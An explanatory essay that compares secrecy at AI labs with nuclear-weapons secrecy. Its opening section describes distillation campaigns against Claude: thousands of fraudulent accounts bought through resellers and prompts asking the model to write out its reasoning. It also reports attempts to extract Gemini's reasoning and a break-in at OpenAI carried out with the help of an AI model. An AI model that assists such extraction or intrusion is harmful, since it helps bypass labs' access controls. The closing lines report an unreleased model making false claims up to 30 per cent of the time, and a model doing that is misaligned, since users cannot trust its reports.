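In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 exchanges per account.

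| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence cited, besides technical traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording of politically sensitive answers | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, accounts traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
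| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use | Timing that matched its public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the traffic and DeepSeek for less than one per cent, although DeepSeek was by far the best known of the three.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It believes the companies bought access from resellers, who spread requests over many accounts and replaced each account as Anthropic closed it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. A single request looked harmless, but Anthropic's staff recognised the campaigns by the tens of thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one narrow skill.

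Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to an answer it had already given. Worked reasoning is valuable training material because a model trained on it can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

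Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions and that other companies had seen some of the same actors. But it published totals and descriptions without logs, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. It also had a stake in the conclusion because it supports limits on chip exports to China. In the same post, it argued that Chinese progress owed a good deal to American models and so did not show that the limits had failed.

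The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier accusation about OpenAI's models. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on the R1 reasoning model in September 2025, the researchers said they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI. They acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text by OpenAI's models. The accusation they were addressing was narrower than the one Anthropic made five months later.

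Other labs gave similar accounts that month. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that people linked to DeepSeek had got around its access limits by routing requests through third parties. Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning. It did not name the culprit, but said such attempts generally came from private companies and researchers around the world.

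By late autumn, three US security agencies and the House Homeland Security Committee had made similar accusations. It is hard to tell how much independent evidence these accusations add, because the labs hold the records of who queried their models.

### How much ability moves across

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested distillation by training open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first judged these models about as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but little of its knowledge, and that they had barely improved on tasks the copied answers did not cover.

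Later results with reasoning models were much stronger. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition. The same starting model reached 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's examples. A group led from Stanford raised another Qwen model's score on the same competition from about 27 to 57 per cent by training it on just 1,000 worked solutions from a Gemini model.

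These findings are consistent if the effect of distillation depends mostly on how capable the student model already is. A weak model can't acquire broad knowledge from a few hundred thousand answers, but a strong one may already have that knowledge and need only examples of how to use it. Chinese labs start from strong models, so distillation probably helps them.

This doesn't show that their progress mostly came from Claude. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, argued that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make much difference to a model of its size. He is probably right about DeepSeek's abilities in general, though the Stanford result is a reason not to rely on counts alone. The case against MiniMax is much stronger. Anthropic's post contains no estimate of how well any of the three companies' models would have done without Claude's answers,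 and only the companies could run that comparison.

Distillation is cheap. If each of the 16 million answers ran to 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Even at $125 per million tokens, the price that IBTimes UK gives for Mythos Preview's output, the answers would have cost $4 million. Long coding sessions would raise the cost, but it would still be small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a frontier model can cost to train.

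### Whether it is theft

Anthropic wrote that the companies had "illicitly" extracted Claude's capabilities and violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. The Hacker News (2026) changed the word to "illegally", which is a stronger claim. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

American trade secret law could support either side. It expressly allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it, and distillation looks much like that. But it also treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, and using 24,000 accounts under false pretences seems to qualify. A court would still have to decide whether abilities that are visible in the answers a lab sells to millions of people are secret at all.

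Many critics consider the complaint hypocritical because the labs trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of books. That history weakens the labs' moral position more than their legal one, since a company that has infringed copyright can still enforce its contracts.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the companies got access by fraud and used it in breach of contract. "Theft" is a poor word for this because it suggests that they took the weights, which nobody has alleged.

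### What explosions revealed

The bombing of Hiroshima showed every physicist that an atomic bomb was possible. Ten German scientists heard the news on 6 August 1945 at Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence was secretly recording them. Several refused to believe it. Eight days later Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the wartime German uranium work, gave the others a largely correct lecture on how such a bomb could work. Newspaper reports helped him, but knowing that someone had succeeded also showed him which of his assumptions to drop.

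The Soviet Union learned less physics from Hiroshima than it otherwise would have, because its spies had already supplied so much. It did learn that the bomb worked, and two weeks later Stalin put the Soviet project under a special committee with priority access to the country's resources.

Four years later the Soviet Union gave itself away. It tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949 in Kazakhstan and announced nothing. On 3 September an American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust on a paper filter. Splitting atoms leaves a mixture of isotopes, in proportions that depend on the fuel, and each isotope decays at its own rate. If two of them start in a known ratio R₀ and analysts later measure a ratio R, the time since the explosion is

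t = ln(R₀ / R) / (λ₁ − λ₂),

where λ is the decay rate of each, equal to 0.693 divided by its half-life. Molybdenum-99 has a half-life of 2.75 days and barium-140 one of about 12.75 days. After five days the ratio of the first to the second falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value. By such methods American scientists established that the dust came from a plutonium bomb and roughly when it had gone off.

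President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Three days earlier, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. Soviet secrecy had worked very well against American intelligence until the Soviet Union tested the bomb.

Fallout could also reveal part of a weapon's design. In March 1954, ash from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Japanese chemists found that the ash contained uranium-237, which forms when very fast neutrons strike ordinary uranium. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, concluded without any leaked information that much of the bomb's energy came from ordinary uranium, a fact the United States had classified.

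A 1963 treaty moved American, British and Soviet nuclear tests underground, which kept most of the debris out of rivals' air filters. Seismologists could still detect the larger explosions.

### Captured aircraft and copied code

A weapon used in combat can also fall into enemy hands. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after missions against Japan. The Soviet Union, then neutral in that war, kept them. Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft, and Tupolev's engineers took one apart and measured every piece. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, about two years after the order, and Soviet factories built more than 800.

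The engineers had complete aircraft to work from and still needed those two years, partly because Soviet mills rolled metal in different thicknesses. A distiller is in some ways worse off than Tupolev, because he can observe the model's behavior but not its parts.

A state can protect a secret weapon by limiting its use, as the US did with the F-117 stealth aircraft. In the aircraft's early years, the Air Force flew it only at night, from a remote base in Nevada. Regular use in war later raised the risk of losing one. On 27 March 1999 a Yugoslav missile crew shot one down near Belgrade, and local people carried off pieces of the wreck. A former Croatian military chief later claimed that Chinese agents had bought some of the pieces. Chinese sources denied it, and no one has shown that the parts contributed to any later Chinese aircraft. By then the design was more than twenty years old, so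 the loss probably mattered less than it would have in 1983.

The closest parallel to distillation comes from the NSA's hacking tools. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a group which other researchers link to China had used variants of some of these tools in 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt the tools from traffic recorded during an attack on its own computers. If so, the NSA lost them by using them on a target that was able to copy them.

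### Selling access every day

Using a system therefore reveals things about it, whether it is classified or a commercial secret. States have lost less this way mainly because they rarely use their most secret weapons. Only two nuclear bombs have exploded in war, and the nuclear powers have carried out about 2,000 tests in total, whereas MiniMax alone allegedly got 13 million answers out of Claude. The people who operate a secret weapon also hold clearances, while most of a lab's users need little more than an account and a means of payment.

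Vetting would help a lab only up to a point. Harold Martin and Joshua Schulte both held clearances, and the contractor in the Mythos case had legitimate access of some kind. Vetting would also shrink the lab's business, and a lab needs paying customers to fund its next model, whereas a state can consider its money well spent on a bomber that stays in its hangar for years.

Labs can make distillation harder by hiding a model's detailed reasoning, checking customers' identities and watching for repetitive traffic. Anthropic is also developing ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for honest customers. This is difficult because a clear explanation teaches a student model for much the same reasons that it helps a person.

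A lab that wants to give away almost nothing has to keep its model to itself or share it with very few others. Anthropic tried sharing Mythos with a small group through Glasswing, but by late May 2026 the scheme had grown to roughly 200 organisations in 15 countries, according to IBTimes UK. Each new member could repair its own software, which was the scheme's purpose, but also brought in more employees and contractors who could pass their access on.

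## Design secrets in nuclear weapons programs

Even after an explosion shows a rival that a bomb works, the rival needs a design, plutonium or enriched uranium, and people who can make the parts. In June 1945 the Soviet Union obtained a detailed description of a bomb that the United States had not yet tested, but it still needed four years to build a copy.

### The spies at Los Alamos

Los Alamos designed two kinds of atomic bomb. The Hiroshima bomb used the gun method, which was comparatively simple. In 1944 the laboratory's physicists found that this method would not work with plutonium, so they turned most of their effort to implosion, which was harder. They tested an implosion bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and an American aircraft dropped another on Nagasaki on 9 August.

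Klaus Fuchs knew more about the implosion bomb than any other known spy. He was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British bomb project and begun spying for the Soviet Union in 1941. In August 1944 he came to Los Alamos with a British mission and worked on the theory of implosion. The following June he gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

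Theodore Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at 18, was the youngest scientist on the Manhattan Project and worked on experiments that tested implosion. In October 1944 he visited the Communist Party's office in New York and eventually met Sergey Kurnakov, a military writer for a Soviet paper. Hall gave him a report on the Los Alamos scientists and the basic science of implosion, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. A Soviet cable from New York to Moscow that November gave Hall's full name and described the report. American codebreakers later read the cable through the Venona project, whose results the government began to publish in 1995.

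David Greenglass was an Army machinist who made parts for experiments at Los Alamos. In mid-1945 he passed on a sketch of the implosion bomb with notes, according to Pruitt on the History channel's website. He knew little physics, and his sketch would not have helped the Soviet designers much by itself.

In 2019 historians confirmed a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) reports that documents at the laboratory suggest he was not the most damaging of the four, although some have called him that.

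### How the Soviet program used the reports

Soviet leaders did not fully trust their spies' reports. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected disinformation. By the summer of 1945 he, Stalin and the foreign minister, Molotov, knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency to speed up their own project, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Moscow could check the reports against each other because Fuchs and Hall were spying independently, so a false design would have had to reach both of them.

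Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, had to hide the espionage from his colleagues. He proposed promising lines of research and suggested ideas in seminars, and his colleagues tested the stolen information a second time by investigating them, without knowing where they came from. Because of this secrecy, most of the people who could have used the American documents never saw them, so the Soviet project had some of the same problems with compartmentation that Szilard had complained about in the United States.

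In the second half of 1945, Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, and a few trusted colleagues received Fuchs's documents. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, they were already working on their own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, claims that Beria forced the copy on scientists who had a better and lighter design. The two accounts could both be true, because a Soviet designer whose bomb failed risked prison or worse, so Khariton had good reason to want a bomb that had already worked, whoever gave the order. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design that was lighter and more powerful than the copy.

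Khariton later wrote that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that the Soviet team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. When he asked for 70 people to staff the first design centre, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed several times that number. The engineering caused more trouble than the physics. Khariton had an interest in playing down the spies' help, since he and his colleagues wanted credit for the bomb. According to Kirkus Reviews, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), by the historian David Holloway, found that the project depended heavily on espionage.

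### How much time the spies saved

Groves thought the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, mainly because he believed it had very little usable uranium, according to *Rare photos of the Soviet bomb project* (2012), a post on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data. Uranium was more plentiful than he realised, and the Soviet government used forced labour to mine ore too poor for American companies to bother with. Vannevar Bush and the chemist James Conant made a much more accurate estimate. In September 1944 they told the Secretary of War that, even without spying, any nation with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years.

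Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet bomb program one to two years, according to MiGFlug, though nobody can measure this directly. Bush and Conant's forecast suggests a low figure, because the Soviet Union took about as long with spies as they had expected a capable country to take without them. But the war had wrecked much of Soviet industry, so without espionage the project might well have taken longer than they forecast.

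The speed of the Soviet program depended in large part on how soon it could produce plutonium. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the first Soviet production reactor did not work satisfactorily until the autumn of 1948, less than a year before the test. Without Fuchs's documents, Khariton's team would still have had about three years to develop its own design while it waited for plutonium.

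The spies probably saved the Soviets more time by showing which approaches to skip. The Americans had started with a gun design for plutonium and developed in parallel several ways to produce nuclear material. Soviet planners knew that a plutonium implosion bomb had worked, so they could concentrate on plutonium first. Some of their confidence in this choice came from the Smyth Report, which anyone could buy.

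### Did open discussion at Los Alamos cause the loss?

Oppenheimer won a weekly colloquium at Los Alamos as part of a compromise with Groves. Scientists with white badges could attend and discuss the project with one another, and in return the Army isolated the whole site, censored its mail and restricted travel.

The compromise on compartmentation is a plausible cause of the leak. Under strict compartmentation, a spy could have given away only his own part of the work. Hall was barely 19 and had been at Los Alamos for less than a year, yet he could explain the basic idea of the bomb. Fuchs could describe parts of it that other groups had designed.

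Fuchs worked on implosion, so he did not need the colloquium to learn about it. Under Groves's rules, he would still have had access to much of what he passed on. He had also spied on the plans for a uranium plant while in New York, where the ordinary rules applied, before he came to Los Alamos. Greenglass was able to draw a sketch even though he had no white badge.

Soviet intelligence succeeded at more strictly compartmented sites too, including the Chicago laboratory. George Koval, a Soviet military intelligence officer serving in the US Army, was a radiation safety technician at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, and his job took him into many buildings. Britain was Moscow's main source on the project for a couple of years, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, because Roosevelt and Churchill had partly merged their countries' programs.

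Open discussion probably made the leak broader, especially in Hall's case, but it is unlikely to have caused the loss. A better background check on Fuchs would have prevented more of the loss than ending the colloquium. The British had cleared him despite reports that he was a communist, and the Americans took their word for it. Implosion also required theorists, explosives experts and metallurgists to solve each other's problems in about a year, and they probably could not have done so in separate compartments.

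### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, which can release far more energy. The first American idea for one, the "classical Super", did not work. Early in 1951 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and the physicist Edward Teller proposed a different approach, and the United States tested it successfully in 1952.

Fuchs later testified that he had passed on information about the hydrogen bomb in 1946 and 1947, according to Atomic Archive's *Klaus Fuchs*. In 1946 he had attended a secret conference on the Super and filed a secret patent with the mathematician John von Neumann. The patent allegedly contains one of the first suggestions of radiation implosion, which became central to the 1951 design. How much the Soviet hydrogen bomb owed to espionage is "still quite murky", according to Restricted Data.

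American physicists were already arguing in 1952 about whether Fuchs had helped the Soviet Union develop a hydrogen bomb. Hans Bethe, who had been Fuchs's superior at Los Alamos, thought that Fuchs could only have misled the Soviets, because the Super design he knew was a dead end. Teller replied that the main principle had come up at the 1946 conference, which Fuchs had attended and Bethe had not. Each man's position suited his stance on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe had opposed a crash program to build it and could argue that the 1951 breakthrough had been unpredictable, while Teller had campaigned for it and thought others had held it back.

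The Soviet record tends to support Bethe's view. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb based on a different idea, which the physicist Andrei Sakharov had proposed in 1948. Soviet designers reached the equivalent of Teller and Ulam's concept only in 1954 and tested it in November 1955. If Fuchs had given them the principle in the 1940s, they apparently failed to recognise it for years. That doesn't rule out a contribution, since designers close to the answer in 1954 could have used a hint they hadn't understood in 1948.

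Soviet scientists might also have learned something from the fallout of the 1952 American test, but by their own accounts they had not yet organised its collection and analysis well enough. Another possible source was a secret paper about the hydrogen bomb that the physicist John Wheeler lost on an overnight train to Washington in January 1953. The FBI never found it, and there is no evidence that a spy did.

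Other countries' experience makes independent rediscovery more believable. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. China had received some Soviet nuclear help, but as far as anyone knows it had no hydrogen bomb design to copy. One of the French designers later wrote that a British official had confirmed in 1967 which of the French ideas was right. If so, the French had already found the idea and needed someone to tell them to pursue it.

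### The *Progressive* case

By 1979 five governments knew the concept behind the hydrogen bomb, but it was still classified in the United States. Morland wrote his article for *The Progressive* to show that an outsider could work out the concept and that keeping it secret mainly prevented public debate.

In March 1979 Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, stopped the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. He reasoned that wrongly suppressing the article would do less harm than wrongly allowing it would if it helped another country build a hydrogen bomb. The government's case rested on the born-secret rule.

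The lawsuit made the secret easier to find. As MacKenzie points out, it drew attention to the article and in effect officially confirmed some of Morland's conjectures. Until then, readers could not have distinguished his guesses from any other amateur's. Meanwhile, on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library, a student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed technical report from 1956 that the government had declassified by mistake.

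In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had pieced together his own account. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the government can classify a private citizen's own idea. Morland soon published a correction because he had got part of the design wrong.

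Morland published a concept. He had no detailed plans, and someone who followed his article would still have needed an atomic bomb first.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Almost two decades after atomic bombs first made the news, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn how much of their design was still secret. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), it wanted to know whether a few capable physicists with no weapons experience could produce a credible design from unclassified information. The "Nth country" was whichever country acquired the bomb next.

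The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released about the experiment. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, started in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use unclassified publications and the laboratory's computers, but no classified information. Even so, they needed clearances, because any bomb they designed would be born secret.

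Their supervising committee communicated with them only in writing. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, said this was to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". An expert's expression could have confirmed a guess, much as the lawsuit later confirmed some of Morland's guesses.

The physicists chose an implosion bomb, although they thought a gun-type bomb would have taken much less time, because implosion offered more to a future weapons program and they found it more interesting. Two reviewers at Livermore remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. The physicists finished their design by the end of 1966 and put it through a hypothetical test in April 1967. After their last briefing at the laboratory, Frank told Dobson that the bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

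The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could design a credible weapon. The design took only three person-years of work, but producing the plutonium would be expensive. The report estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus around $10 million a year to run.

Nobody built the bomb, so experts had to judge the design by calculation. The participants also had advantages that an average team would lack. They ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it. They knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of literature that had not existed in 1943. In an appendix they listed possible security leaks they had come across in the laboratory and in print. The government has blacked out the details, so outsiders can't tell how strictly the experiment kept to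 public knowledge.

### Tacit knowledge

Frank told his audiences that passing on knowledge and understanding was much harder than handing over blueprints. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two social scientists at the University of Edinburgh, developed this idea in 1995, arguing that bomb-making depends so much on tacit knowledge that the world could partly lose the ability if nobody practised it for long enough. Their evidence included interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories, who insisted that even the best computer programs could not replace experienced judgement. They also examined how the bomb had spread.

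Britain is a strong example of how hard it was to copy a bomb even with knowledge of its design. About twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, they wrote down what they remembered so that Britain could copy the implosion bomb. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, remembered especially well because he had been collecting the same information for the Soviet Union. The first plans for a British atomic research establishment, in 1944, called for fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the program employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The British still had to change the design, and they used adhesive tape to fill gaps between parts they could not make precisely enough.

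The dates in this table come from MacKenzie, whose chapter is a version of the 1995 study.

| Country | Help with the design | Years from start to first atomic test | Years from there to first thermonuclear test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None needed beyond its wartime allies | 3 (1942–45) | 7 |
| Soviet Union | Fuchs's documents and other espionage | 4 (1945–49) | 4, or 6 to the 1955 design |
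| Britain | Veterans of Los Alamos | 5 (1947–52) | 5 |
| France | None known | 5 (1955–60) | 8 |
| China | Soviet papers, shredded but legible | About 9 (1955–64) | 3 |

When Moscow withdrew its experts from China in 1960, two Soviet weapons designers who had barely spoken to their hosts left behind shredded documents that the Chinese could still read. American officials have said that China later gave Pakistan a tested weapon design. Pakistan reportedly still needed several years to master implosion.

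No country in the table matched the American time, although all the others knew that a bomb was possible. Tacit knowledge could explain this, but so could the simpler fact that each country had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. Nobody knows how quickly each country's designers could have finished if they had started with enough material. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this problem, and also that designers who wanted to keep testing had an interest in stressing the importance of their own judgement.

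First tests are harder for MacKenzie and Spinardi to explain. As far as they could establish, the first test by every country other than the United States worked. If documents and physics were badly insufficient, some of those tests should have failed. Livermore did fail twice in 1953, despite having access to Los Alamos's records, but its designers had deliberately tried something new. A cruder bomb may need less skill, and designers can learn some of what they need from civilian nuclear power. Hydrogen bombs also seem to depend less on tacit knowledge. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were more confident that they could be built from explicit knowledge, and three of the four other countries moved from fission to hydrogen bombs faster than the United States had.

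The most defensible version of the argument is that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons program but will probably make it slower and more expensive. Dennis reaches this conclusion in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal. It is consistent with the Nth Country Experiment, in which newcomers got as far as a plausible design on paper, and with the British experience, which shows how much work can remain after that.

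### Centrifuges from the Netherlands

Nuclear material is so hard to produce that a leak of production technology can matter more than a leak of the bomb's design. The most damaging known case began at a contractor.

URENCO, a British, Dutch and West German company, enriches uranium in centrifuges. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, so the three governments classified the company's designs. In 1972 FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam that worked for URENCO's Dutch partner, hired the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. Two years later it sent him to the enrichment plant at Almelo for about two weeks to help translate secret German documents about a newer centrifuge. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and information about the firms that made the parts.

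In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons. By then Pakistan was enriching uranium. Khan had brought it documents, and he also knew the materials and had seen a working plant. Pakistan could buy many components from URENCO's own suppliers.

From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold the technology on to Iran, North Korea and Libya, with uneven results. Iran bought its first designs and parts in 1987 and announced only in 2006 that it had enriched uranium in a linked set of centrifuges, although political pressure and a temporary suspension account for some of that delay. Khan promised Libya a nearly complete weapons complex, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have operated it. Libya gave up the program in 2003 and handed over its centrifuge equipment and drawings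 of a bomb.

URENCO's designs were protected both as state secrets and as company property, but a subcontractor that needed a translator still gave classified papers to an employee it had hired for other work. The governments had written the rules, but the subcontractor made many of the day-to-day decisions about who saw the designs.

### What classification protected

Classification was least effective at protecting design principles. Soviet designers found the concept behind the American hydrogen bomb about three years after Teller and Ulam did, possibly with a hint from Fuchs. Morland, who had no clearance, worked out most of it 25 years after the Soviet designers.

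Engineering detail was easier to protect. The Soviet Union needed a spy at the centre of the project to get it, and Pakistan needed a man who had worked with the centrifuges. The US Energy Department still tries to protect such detail. In the released reports on the Nth Country Experiment, it blacked out even the list of public sources the physicists had used.

The delay from keeping designs secret seems to have been fairly short. Britain started with much of the American design and France, as far as anyone knows, started with none of it, yet each took five years to build a bomb. The comparison is rough because France began later and could draw on more published science, but it suggests that secrecy delayed a determined industrial state by perhaps a year or two. The Soviet Union is usually estimated to have saved about as much time by stealing a design. The delay may have been longer for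 a poorer country, but a shortage of plutonium or enriched uranium, and of people who knew how to produce it, probably mattered more than the lack of a design.

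## Training methods and source code at AI labs

Training methods are to an AI lab what a bomb design is to a weapons program. They explain how to build a model, but a rival who learns them still needs chips, data and people who can make them work. A method secret at a lab has several parts:

- The architecture, meaning the size of the model and the arrangement of the calculations inside it.
- The data mixture, meaning what the model learns from and in what proportions.
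- The training recipe, meaning the order of the steps, the settings at each one and the results of experiments that failed.
- The infrastructure code, which spreads the work over thousands of chips and keeps it going when some of them break.

Some training methods are short enough to say aloud. Training a language model takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it learns from. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so it took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind published evidence that developers were making their models too big and training them on too little text. They recommended about 20 tokens for each parameter. At that ratio, the same number of operations would train a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.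 That model should perform better than GPT-3 and cost less than a third as much to run.

The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models to find this ratio, which fits in one sentence. DeepMind published it, but if it had kept the ratio secret, an employee could have revealed it in conversation. The results of failed experiments are just as easy to pass on, and hearing that an approach didn't work can save a rival months. Infrastructure code, however, can run to millions of lines, so a thief has to copy files.

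### Break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems in which OpenAI builds its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer information and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Nobody outside the company could check that judgement until the Times report made the breach public in July 2024.

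*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that OpenAI said it had found and fixed the problem behind the breach. In November 2026, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express described the stolen material as details about GPT-4. OpenAI responded that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Both statements could be true if employees had discussed details of GPT-4 in those channels.

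Later intruders got further. In July 2026 three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. They also reached some internal systems, including OpenAI's main code repository. In late October another security company, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked into Anthropic and accessed Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic's statement mentioned business contacts and basic account records.

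A spy may also find a microphone useful, because people can pass on methods in conversation. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, whom it accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. The accusation is unproven.

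### The theft of Google's designs

The best-documented theft of a lab's methods was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. He copied more than 2,000 pages to a personal account between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Department's list of what he took does not include model weights or methods for training a model.

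According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google discovered the uploads only at the end of December 2023, about nineteen months after the first one, when it had learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* recounts that prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's Google badge while he was in China so that he would seem to be at the office. A document that Ding circulated about his company mentioned Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

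On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage counts because there was too little evidence of this, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had shown that Ding applied to a government talent program in Shanghai, but he applied in late 2023, after the uploads.

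On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low. A British court had given Klaus Fuchs 14 years, and Joshua Schulte received 40 years for leaking the CIA's hacking tools and for other crimes. Stealing commercial secrets can lead to prison, but usually for much less time than leaking classified ones, unless prosecutors can tie the theft to a state.

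The US government did not need to prove that tie to impose sanctions. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding in October. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

No one has publicly shown that Ding's company built a supercomputer from the files. Many of the files described chips that Google designs for itself, so a thief would have had to get similar chips made or adapt the ideas to other chips. Pakistan also had to build an industry around the designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan brought there, but its government paid for the work, while Ding was still looking for investors.

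### Claude Code's source

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its popular programming tool. Companies usually distribute such code in a compressed form that is hard to read, but a debugging file called a source map links it back to the original. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Anthropic had included a 59.8-megabyte source map in a version it put on npm, a public site for sharing software. An intern at another company posted a link at 4:23 a.m. New York time. Within hours, copies of the code, about 512,000 lines long, were spreading on GitHub.

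Anthropic said the leak of its AI coding tool's source code was a packaging mistake "caused by human error" that exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). An early version of the tool had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025.

The code was for Claude Code's harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, lets it use other tools and limits what it may do. Competitors could read, for example, how the tool manages its memory. It always keeps a short index of its notes in view, opens the full notes only when it needs them, and instructs the model to check them against the user's code. Comments in the code also gave test results for an unreleased model, whose eighth version made false claims 29 to 30 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for the fourth.

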